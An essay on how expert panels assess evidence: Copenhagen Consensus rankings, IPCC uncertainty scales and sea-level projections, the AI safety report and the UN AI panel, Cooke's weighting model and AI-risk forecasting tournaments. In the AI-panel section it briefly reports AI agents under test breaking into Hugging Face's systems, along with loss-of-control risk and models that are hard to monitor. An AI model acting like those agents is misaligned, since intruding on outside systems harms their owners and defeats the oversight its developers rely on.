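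Some critics said the climate result was rigged. The New York Review of Books quotes a participating economist as saying that "climate change was set up to fail." The Economist's correspondent, who sat in on the private sessions, rejected this, noting that Cline favoured stronger measures than the Kyoto Protocol. The magazine was a sponsor, but the result does seem to owe more to a narrow range of options than to rigging. All three climate proposals in 2004 involved steep emissions cuts soon. The panel liked a critic's suggestion of a carbon tax that started at about $2 a tonne and rose slowly, but didn't rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. Sachs thought that with more time the panel might have made headlines for supporting a carbon tax.

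Later panels were no clearer about carbon taxes. In 2009 the panel rated a $3 global carbon tax "very poor". In 2012 a panel with four of the same five members called a tax of about $5, rising over time, "a sensible policy", but again left it unranked.

How the organisers bundle proposals also affects the ranking. The 2004 HIV/AIDS package, which ranked first, cost $27 billion and had a benefit-cost ratio of 43. One part of it, condoms and treatment for sex workers, had an implied ratio of nearly 500. If that part cost $1 billion, the other $26 billion would have a ratio of about 25, below both malaria control and micronutrients. If the package had been split in two, its parts would have taken first place and perhaps fourth.

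Bundling proposals can also combine their benefits. In 2012 the panel merged a nutrition proposal from the hunger paper with a similar one from the education paper, counted both kinds of benefit and ranked the result first. It also combined the benefits of crop research, which included gains for biodiversity. Counting all the benefits is sound, but a proposal that only one specialist happened to suggest could not gain in this way. The nutrition package included treatment for worms, which the panel also ranked separately, in fourth place.

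### How the items turned out

Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004) forecast that the HIV/AIDS package would prevent about 28 million infections by 2010, assuming 45 million new infections over eight years without it. In 2007 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, cut its figures sharply, and its later estimates put actual infections in that period at roughly 20 million. Programmes prevented some infections, but the 45 million figure was probably far too high. If the package had prevented the same share of about 20 million infections, its benefit-cost ratio would have dropped from 43 to about 19, which is still good value but well below the ratio for malaria control.

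The panel was right that HIV deserved a lot more money, and donors spent it. Lomborg credits the list with millions in extra Danish spending. The far larger American programme, PEPFAR, can't be a result of the list, because President Bush announced it in January 2003. It also relied heavily on antiretroviral drugs, while the panel's package was mostly prevention. A 2011 trial found that early treatment almost stops people from infecting their partners. HIV prevention fell to 19th in 2008, which Lomborg attributed to progress since 2004.

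Malaria control was the panels' best recommendation. Annual deaths fell from more than 850,000 in 2000 to under 600,000 in 2019, while Africa's population grew fast. A 2015 *Nature* paper estimated that insecticide-treated nets, a central part of the 2004 proposal, accounted for about two thirds of the cases averted by control measures in Africa. The drug subsidy that ranked second in 2012 did worse. It made good drugs cheaper and easier to find, but many went to people who didn't have malaria, and within months of the ranking the Global Fund decided to end it as a separate scheme.

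The broad case for micronutrients has held up, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the panels thought. Iodized salt has spread to most of the world's households. Early trials suggested that vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by nearly a quarter, but a trial of about a million Indian children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been chance. Pooled results still suggest a reduction of about 12%. Iron, which the 2004 panel singled out, turned out to carry a risk. In a 2006 trial in Zanzibar, where malaria was common, children who took it were more likely to die or need hospital treatment. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that makes its own estimates, has for years recommended both malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, which is some independent support for the panels.

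The evidence for deworming is still in dispute. The claim that it improves children's schooling and later income rests largely on one experiment in Kenya, whose 20-year follow-up found that treated children earned about 13% more per hour as adults. Cochrane reviews, which pool many trials, have found little or no effect of mass treatment on growth, test scores or school attendance. GiveWell dropped deworming from its top charities in 2022. Treatment is so cheap that even a modest chance of higher earnings could justify it, but the evidence was too weak to justify ranking it fourth, ahead of several proposals with higher benefit-cost ratios.

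Nobody can check the benefits of a Doha trade agreement because governments never concluded one. The talks broke down in July 2008, two months after the panel ranked the agreement second. Forecasts of the benefits also varied widely. In 2004 the Copenhagen Consensus Center put the benefits of free trade at up to $2,400 billion a year. A year later Kym Anderson, who had written the panel's trade paper, co-wrote World Bank estimates of about $290 billion a year for freeing all trade in goods. Research has since found that job losses lasted a decade or more in American towns that competed with Chinese imports, so the "modest adjustment costs" look too low. The panel may have been right that the benefits of freer trade exceed its costs, but it ranked the agreement as if governments would adopt it.

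The panels ranked clean-energy research second in 2009, but in both 2008 and 2012 they placed it one rank below the budget cutoff. Lomborg hoped that research would make renewable energy cheaper than fossil fuels by the middle of the century. Solar panels fell in price by about 90% in the decade after 2009, and by 2020 solar or wind was the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world. Lomborg was right that cheap technology matters more than almost anything else, but research was not the only reason prices fell. Researchers at MIT attributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels up to 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices. This supports Yohe's view that research needs buyers, but no panel ranked subsidies like Germany's.

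The price falls also undermine the low benefit-cost ratios for cutting emissions, since cheaper technology makes cuts cheaper. Britain's official climate advisers, quoted in a London School of Economics commentary, found that cheaper offshore wind and batteries had brought the expected cost of the country's 80% emissions-reduction target well below their 2008 estimate.

Research on marine cloud whitening has barely started, so it is too early to say whether it deserved first place. Australian scientists have run small trials over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020, and in 2024 the Californian city of Alameda stopped an outdoor spraying test after a few weeks.

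## Assessing evidence without ranking: the IPCC model and its use for AI

The Copenhagen Consensus panels ranked climate policies, and the results depended heavily on the discount rate and on which policies the specialists had proposed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) leaves the ranking to governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Its volunteer authors work in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions.

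### From outline to approved summary

Each assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft a chapter outline for governments to approve. Governments can already shape the result at this stage, and some oil-producing countries have objected to mentions of fossil fuels. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose from the nominees. For the 2013 report on the physical climate, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 contributing authors.

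The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second draft to experts and governments. An early version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally gave expert reviewers eight weeks. Authors have to respond to every comment, and the 2021 report on the physical climate received about 78,000 comments. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who don't write any of it. In its guidance on author roles, the IPCC (2024) asks them to make sure that authors properly consider the comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

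The Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists read, comes last. Delegates go through it line by line with the authors present, and a sentence passes only if no government maintains an objection to it. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line discussion (IPCC, 2024).

Delegates can weaken the summary during the approval session, but a government can't easily dismiss a summary that its own delegates approved. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the IPCC's organisers that delegates had removed about three quarters of the summary's text on his subject. They had cut whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The chapter itself was unchanged, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

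The same session helps explain why the IPCC doesn't rank policies. A ranking needs a discount rate and a value for lives saved, and member governments disagree about both. Some governments would also see their preferred policy ranked last, and they could block the ranking. The IPCC therefore describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions comes close to ranking the options. One chart shows how much each of several dozen options could reduce emissions by 2030, and at what cost. The chart groups them by sector instead of ordering them, but any finance ministry can sort them, and solar and wind power come out on top. The ministry then has to decide how much weight to give jobs, land or energy security.

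### What "likely" means

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two separate scales for expressing uncertainty. The first, likelihood, assigns each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
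| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms' probability ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is also "likely", and authors should pick the most precise term the evidence supports. When the IPCC gives a "likely range" for a quantity, the chance that the true value falls outside it may be as high as one in three, so engineers who treat the top of the range as a worst case are mistaken.

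The second scale, confidence, has five levels from very low to very high. Authors set the level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among studies and experts (low, medium or high), with no formula for combining the two. "Medium confidence" means that the evidence or the agreement has gaps. Confidence levels aren't probabilities, so "medium" doesn't mean 50%. Authors normally state a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding.

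The note was partly meant to fix inconsistent terms. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) records that in the 2007 assessment the group on the physical climate had mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts had mixed likelihood and confidence. Readers therefore met different terms for the same kind of uncertainty in different volumes. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own judgements before discussing them, as Delphi organisers had had participants do since the 1950s.

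Readers don't interpret probability terms such as "very likely" as the IPCC defines them. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, even when participants had the definitions in front of them. In a 2014 paper, the same team reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries. Printing the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought the answers closer to the definitions.

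Misreading a probability phrase matters most for rare disasters. Suppose authors call a $1 trillion loss "very unlikely", meaning a 5% chance, so the expected loss is $50 billion. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 25% will calculate an expected loss of $250 billion and may rank the risk several places higher. Panels that rank risks should therefore ask for numerical probabilities.

### How the temperature projections turned out

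In 1990 the IPCC's first report projected that, if emissions carried on as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. The actual rate since then has been close to 0.2°C, at the bottom of the range. Most of the gap arose because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than in the report's scenario.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. That number rose to 14 after the researchers accounted for differences between the emissions each projection had assumed and actual emissions.

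These forecasts are conditional, so the second figure is the fairer test of the climate science. But a minister in 1990 who wanted to know how hot 2020 would be needed the emissions forecast too, so the relevant score for that purpose is ten out of 17. Either result is much better evidence of skill than the 70% realization rate of the Japanese Delphi surveys, because reviewers compared predicted temperatures with measured ones and could not grade a forecast "partially realized". However, global average temperature is the quantity that climate models predict best.

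### Ice sheets and the 2007 range

Sea level is harder to project, because it depends partly on how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica slide into the ocean. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. Many readers thought that scientists had become less worried.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected up to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in glacier flow, because satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up in ways that the models could not reproduce. The IPCC explained the omission in the report's summary, adding that acceleration might raise the upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres and that it could not rule out larger values, but newspapers quoted the 59-centimetre figure.

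Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* and traced the omission to the drafting. The old models were clearly wrong about West Antarctica, nothing had replaced them, and the drafters could not agree on a number.

A team can lose the upper end of a range without anyone arguing that the danger is small. Suppose five authors think sea level could rise by at most 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.0 metres. If every author must accept the text, the range will tend to stop at 0.6, although three of the five think the sea could rise further. The median would be 0.7 and the mean about 1.0. Consensus drafting can therefore work as an aggregation rule that picks the lowest upper bound, but nobody has to announce or defend that rule, as they would if they chose the median.

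Leaving out a process that nobody can quantify also has the same effect as assuming it will contribute nothing, and people who cite the number rarely include the caveat. The IPCC has since changed its practice. For very high emissions, its 2021 report gives a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 and then states separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out. That warning drew partly on expert elicitation about ice sheets. It has no probability attached, so a planner learns that such a rise is possible but not how much to spend preparing for it.

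### Do assessments err on the side of least drama?

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2013) argue that the sea-level range is part of a pattern. They propose that scientists lean towards less dramatic estimates because they value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, and because critics criticize exaggerated forecasts more harshly than timid ones.

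There is good evidence that climate projections have underestimated sea level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) found that satellites had measured a sea level rise of 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with a best estimate of 2.0 millimetres in the IPCC's projections. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues (2007) found that September sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006, compared with 2.5% in the average model.

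Other cases don't fit this pattern. The 1990 temperature forecast was too high. The 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no scientific basis that the IPCC withdrew in 2010. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the report's regional chapters that year and found the main conclusions sound, but noted that the summaries had concentrated on harmful effects without explaining why. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the sea-level projection from the mid-1990s was nearly right, at about 8 centimetres over 30 years against an actual 9. It had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset this.

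The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Brysse and colleagues make. The IPCC has not consistently overestimated or underestimated global temperature, but it has tended to understate processes that its models represent badly, above all melting ice. Caution may not be the cause, because a model that leaves out a process will underestimate its effects even if its author is not cautious. Both causes would produce the same estimates, so only interviews or drafting records could distinguish them. Either way, the remedy for someone running a panel is to ask what the estimate leaves out and record each expert's upper bound before the group discusses it.

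### The International AI Safety Report

Under the IPCC's method, independent scientists write the assessments and governments approve them. The first international assessments of AI were also written by independent scientists, but left out most of the government approval process.

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, has chaired it throughout. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, with 96 experts according to the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report*, appeared on 29 January 2025. Two shorter updates followed. The first, in October 2025, covered advances in models that reason step by step and new evidence that these models are hard to monitor. The Australian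 Government's *Second key update* (2025), published that November, covers technical safeguards and risk management, and notes that the series makes no specific policy recommendations.

The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026. According to its abstract (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, while the experts had full discretion over the content. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has nobody on that panel. This is one drawback of dropping government approval. Governments can't water the text down, but they can easily ignore a report they never had to agree to.

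### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is to produce one annual summary report that is policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive", wording similar to the IPCC's. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel may also issue briefs on particular subjects. Its work cannot cover military uses.

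The Secretary-General's office picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected, and its delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, co-chair the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that four members work mainly for big American technology companies, although governments had wanted to keep the panel free of industry influence.

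The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* less than four months later, on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. On 21 September it published a brief on an incident at OpenAI, and in November it published another on how countries can build their own AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the November brief. The next annual report is for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

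The two AI bodies are not independent. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and three other members of the panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) helped write the safety report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The UN's preliminary report cites that edition repeatedly, including for one of its central points, that by the time policy makers have good evidence about AI it may be too late to act. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore closer to one judgement than to two.

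### Speed, approval and disagreement compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Shorter publications | Special reports, which take two or three years | Two updates in 2025 | Two briefs by November 2026 |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | The experts, with advice from government nominees | The panel |
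| Disagreement | Low agreement reduces the stated confidence | Authors describe the competing views | Members affirm a broad consensus and list gaps in the evidence |

AI assessments need to be more frequent than climate assessments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites research showing that the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the slower rate held for six years, about the length of an IPCC assessment cycle, the length would grow more than a thousandfold, and an assessment on that timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

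The Council on Foreign Relations notes, however, that the panel's quicker briefs go through less checking than its annual reports, and that the founding resolution left out the procedural rules that IPCC governments had settled in a plenary. Governments could not agree on such rules for the panel. Developing countries had wanted governments to keep some say over its work, and richer countries opposed this. The General Assembly keeps one form of control, since it can decide whether the panel continues when it reviews its digital policies in its 2027–28 session.

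A panel without governments can still have trouble with consensus. In the preliminary report, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and nobody has to endorse every point. This lets dissenters sign but hides who disagreed and about what. The report's executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is true of both a 1% chance and a 60% chance, so two members with very different estimates of the risk could both accept the sentence. An IPCC author would have had to choose a term from the scale or report low confidence.

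Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that consensus has another cost. He objects that the panel's definition describes machines that perceive, learn and act without mentioning the people who build them, and that this omission is a political choice in a text written to sound neutral. He is right about the definition, but the report also states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, so a regulator who reads beyond the definition will know whom to regulate.

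The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treats a tail risk better than the 2007 sea-level range did. It followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it refuses to treat its own uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief gives no probability, but it makes clear that this doesn't mean the risk is zero.

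### What the first AI report said about AI's abilities

The first full edition of the safety report was partly out of date when it appeared. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and a few weeks later OpenAI published test results for its o3 model that were far better than earlier models' in programming and science. Bengio had to add a note about these results at the front.

That edition listed things that most experts agreed AI could not yet do. One was to carry out long projects independently, such as several days of programming. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Another was to avoid false statements reliably, and the UN panel still counted factual accuracy among AI's weaknesses in July 2026.

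The authors credited AI with solving textbook mathematics problems up to graduate level. Several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had predicted. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The report described the systems of 2024 correctly, so these are not forecasting errors. It said that experts disagreed about whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Progress was rapid, but only a complete halt could have contradicted that forecast. An honest account of disagreement can be as hard to grade as the vaguest Delphi item. If each expert had given a probability that AI would manage a week-long programming project by the end of 2026, reviewers could now tell which of them to listen to.

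The first edition reported a broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it improbable but severe enough to prepare for. The Hugging Face break-in happened about 18 months later. It counts against the experts who had called the danger implausible, but it doesn't settle the argument, because people stopped the agents. The UN panel judged that the incident combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

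## Choosing and weighting experts: tested accuracy, trained forecasters and AI systems

When experts disagree as widely as those behind the first AI safety report did about losing control of AI, a panel's answer depends on how it weights their estimates. Equal weighting is simplest because it needs no extra questions, and individual errors partly cancel out. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues put the useful group size at 5 to 12 people, with little gain beyond that. One member sometimes beats the group, but age, experience and standing among peers rarely predict who will. Performance weighting tests the experts first to try to identify the more accurate ones.

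### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, the best-known form of performance weighting, in the late 1980s. The organiser collects ten to fifteen test questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the experts don't know but the organiser knows or can soon find out. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking about future measurements where possible and having at least two specialists check that the questions are fair.

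Experts answer the test questions and the real ones in the same form. They usually give three percentiles: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score compares those shares with what happened. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula:

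T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. The calibration score C is the probability that such an expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert can be well calibrated and still unhelpful, because very wide ranges are safe. The information score I rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser takes the span that covers every expert's answers and the true value, adds 10% at each end, and calculates the share rₖ of that span taken up by each of the expert's four intervals:

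I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the test questions

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score (C × I), but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. On a typical question, A's percentiles are 10, 35 and 70, B's are 80, 95 and 110, and C's are 50, 55 and 60. With margins added, the range runs from 0 to 120.

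| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 77% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 23% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.92 | 0.003 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges but gets zero weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Information scores differ by a factor of five and calibration scores by a factor of more than 400, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. The panel's answer is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If A gives an event a 20% chance and B gives it 60%, the panel's probability is 0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 60%, or about 29%.

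### How much weighting gains

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this proves little, because the researchers in those studies tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them. They also judged the results by C × I (calibration times information), the same formula that sets the weights.

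A fair test of performance weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by removing one question at a time, and performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies in one analysis, but no significant advantage across 40 in another.

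Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined prediction of 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The weighted panel then gives tails only a 32% chance and is scored on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the same error in reverse. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

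Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of them, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but information roughly doubled, which means the ranges were about half as wide. Narrower ranges suit an engineer who wants a usable estimate, but they are less welcome to someone worried about tail risk, because the ends of the range are what matter and a test on two or three held-back questions can hardly show whether they are too close together.

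For single best guesses, the extra gain from weighting is small. Cooke and colleagues found that, compared with averaging the experts' medians, pooling their full ranges with equal weights cut the typical error by about 32%, and adding performance weights raised the cut to 39%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them, which any panel can do without test questions. The comparison also favours weighting, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

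Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, a co-author of the 1999 review of Delphi experiments, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because substantive expertise is so hard to measure. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas a typical panel collects about ten from each expert. Cooke objected in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the public data on experts' performance.

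Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts are only noise. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary by luck alone. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5% of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Some experts are better calibrated than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. This answers Bolger and Rowe on whether real differences exist, but not on whether ten questions can measure them well enough.

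Another problem is that the answers to test questions often share a cause, for example when the questions cover the same indicator in several regions, so one surprise can make an expert wrong on all of them. When Calleo later simulated such questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. Calleo also found that 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science panels carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

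### The ice-sheet panels

The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk specialist Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much faster the ice sheets might slide into the sea, which the IPCC had left out of its 2007 sea-level range. Their first study, published in 2013, gave a median contribution to sea-level rise of 29 centimetres by 2100 and a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres.

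Colson and Cooke list the scores for that panel, in which ten experts answered 11 test questions. Equal weights scored 0.49 for calibration and 0.52 for information. The standard performance weights scored 0.40 and 1.55, the same as the best expert, because the method gave that expert all the weight. A version that sets weights separately for each question scored 0.62 and 1.04.

In 2018, the second exercise asked 20 experts to answer 16 test questions and estimate how snowfall, melting and ice flow would each change in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one question, which asks for three percentiles of Greenland's contribution to sea level in a world 5°C warmer by 2100. For that scenario, the study published in 2019 included a total rise of more than two metres by 2100 in its 90%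 range, so the panel gave such a rise a chance of at least 5%. *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise* compares this with the IPCC's 2013 likely range, which ended at 0.98 metres. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a "likely" range covers less of the probability than a 90% range does. But the elicitation gave planners a probability, while the IPCC's later warning of a two-metre rise did not.

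It is unclear how far to trust that probability, because the weights behind it depended heavily on the choice of test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the 2018 weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them received all of it in some versions and none in others. A coastal planner would also want to see the result with the experts weighted equally, and how much the two results differ.

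### Averaging, and what an outlier does

Different ways of combining answers from the same experts, with the same weights, can give different results. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal proposed another way to combine the first ice-sheet panel's judgements, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. One simple method is to average the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, this gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both consider almost impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a range from about 0 to 11. Colson and Cooke report that percentile averaging produced ranges so overconfident that a statistical test would reject them in 18 of 33 studies.

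To combine experts' estimates of the probability of a single event, organisers mostly use the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the last of these, they convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
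| 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus 60% | 13.4% | 2% | 3.8% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 1.4% | 1% | 0.2% |

One alarmed expert raises the mean far more than the median. One extremely confident sceptic barely moves the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds to about a seventh of its previous value, and a sceptic who answers exactly zero reduces it to zero whatever the others think. Organisers who use the geometric mean of odds therefore need to ask whether anyone who wrote "0.0001%" meant it. Its advantage is that if all the experts learn the same new fact and update correctly, the organiser gets the same result whether they combine the estimates before or after the update, which is not true of the mean.

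### Subject experts and superforecasters

Test questions are hard to find for a risk that has never happened, so an organiser can look instead for people who were accurate on other questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team identified the first of them in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies.

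The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared 80 superforecasters with 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, and they could earn money both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

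The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Four months of debate with money at stake changed few minds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a neutral sample of their fields.

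The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much, and one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Their estimates were much closer over a longer period, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years.

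Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have since resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
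| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are not independent, because all of them are explained by language models improving faster than expected. The evidence is therefore closer to that from a single question, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Four independent results would favour them by about 65 to 1.

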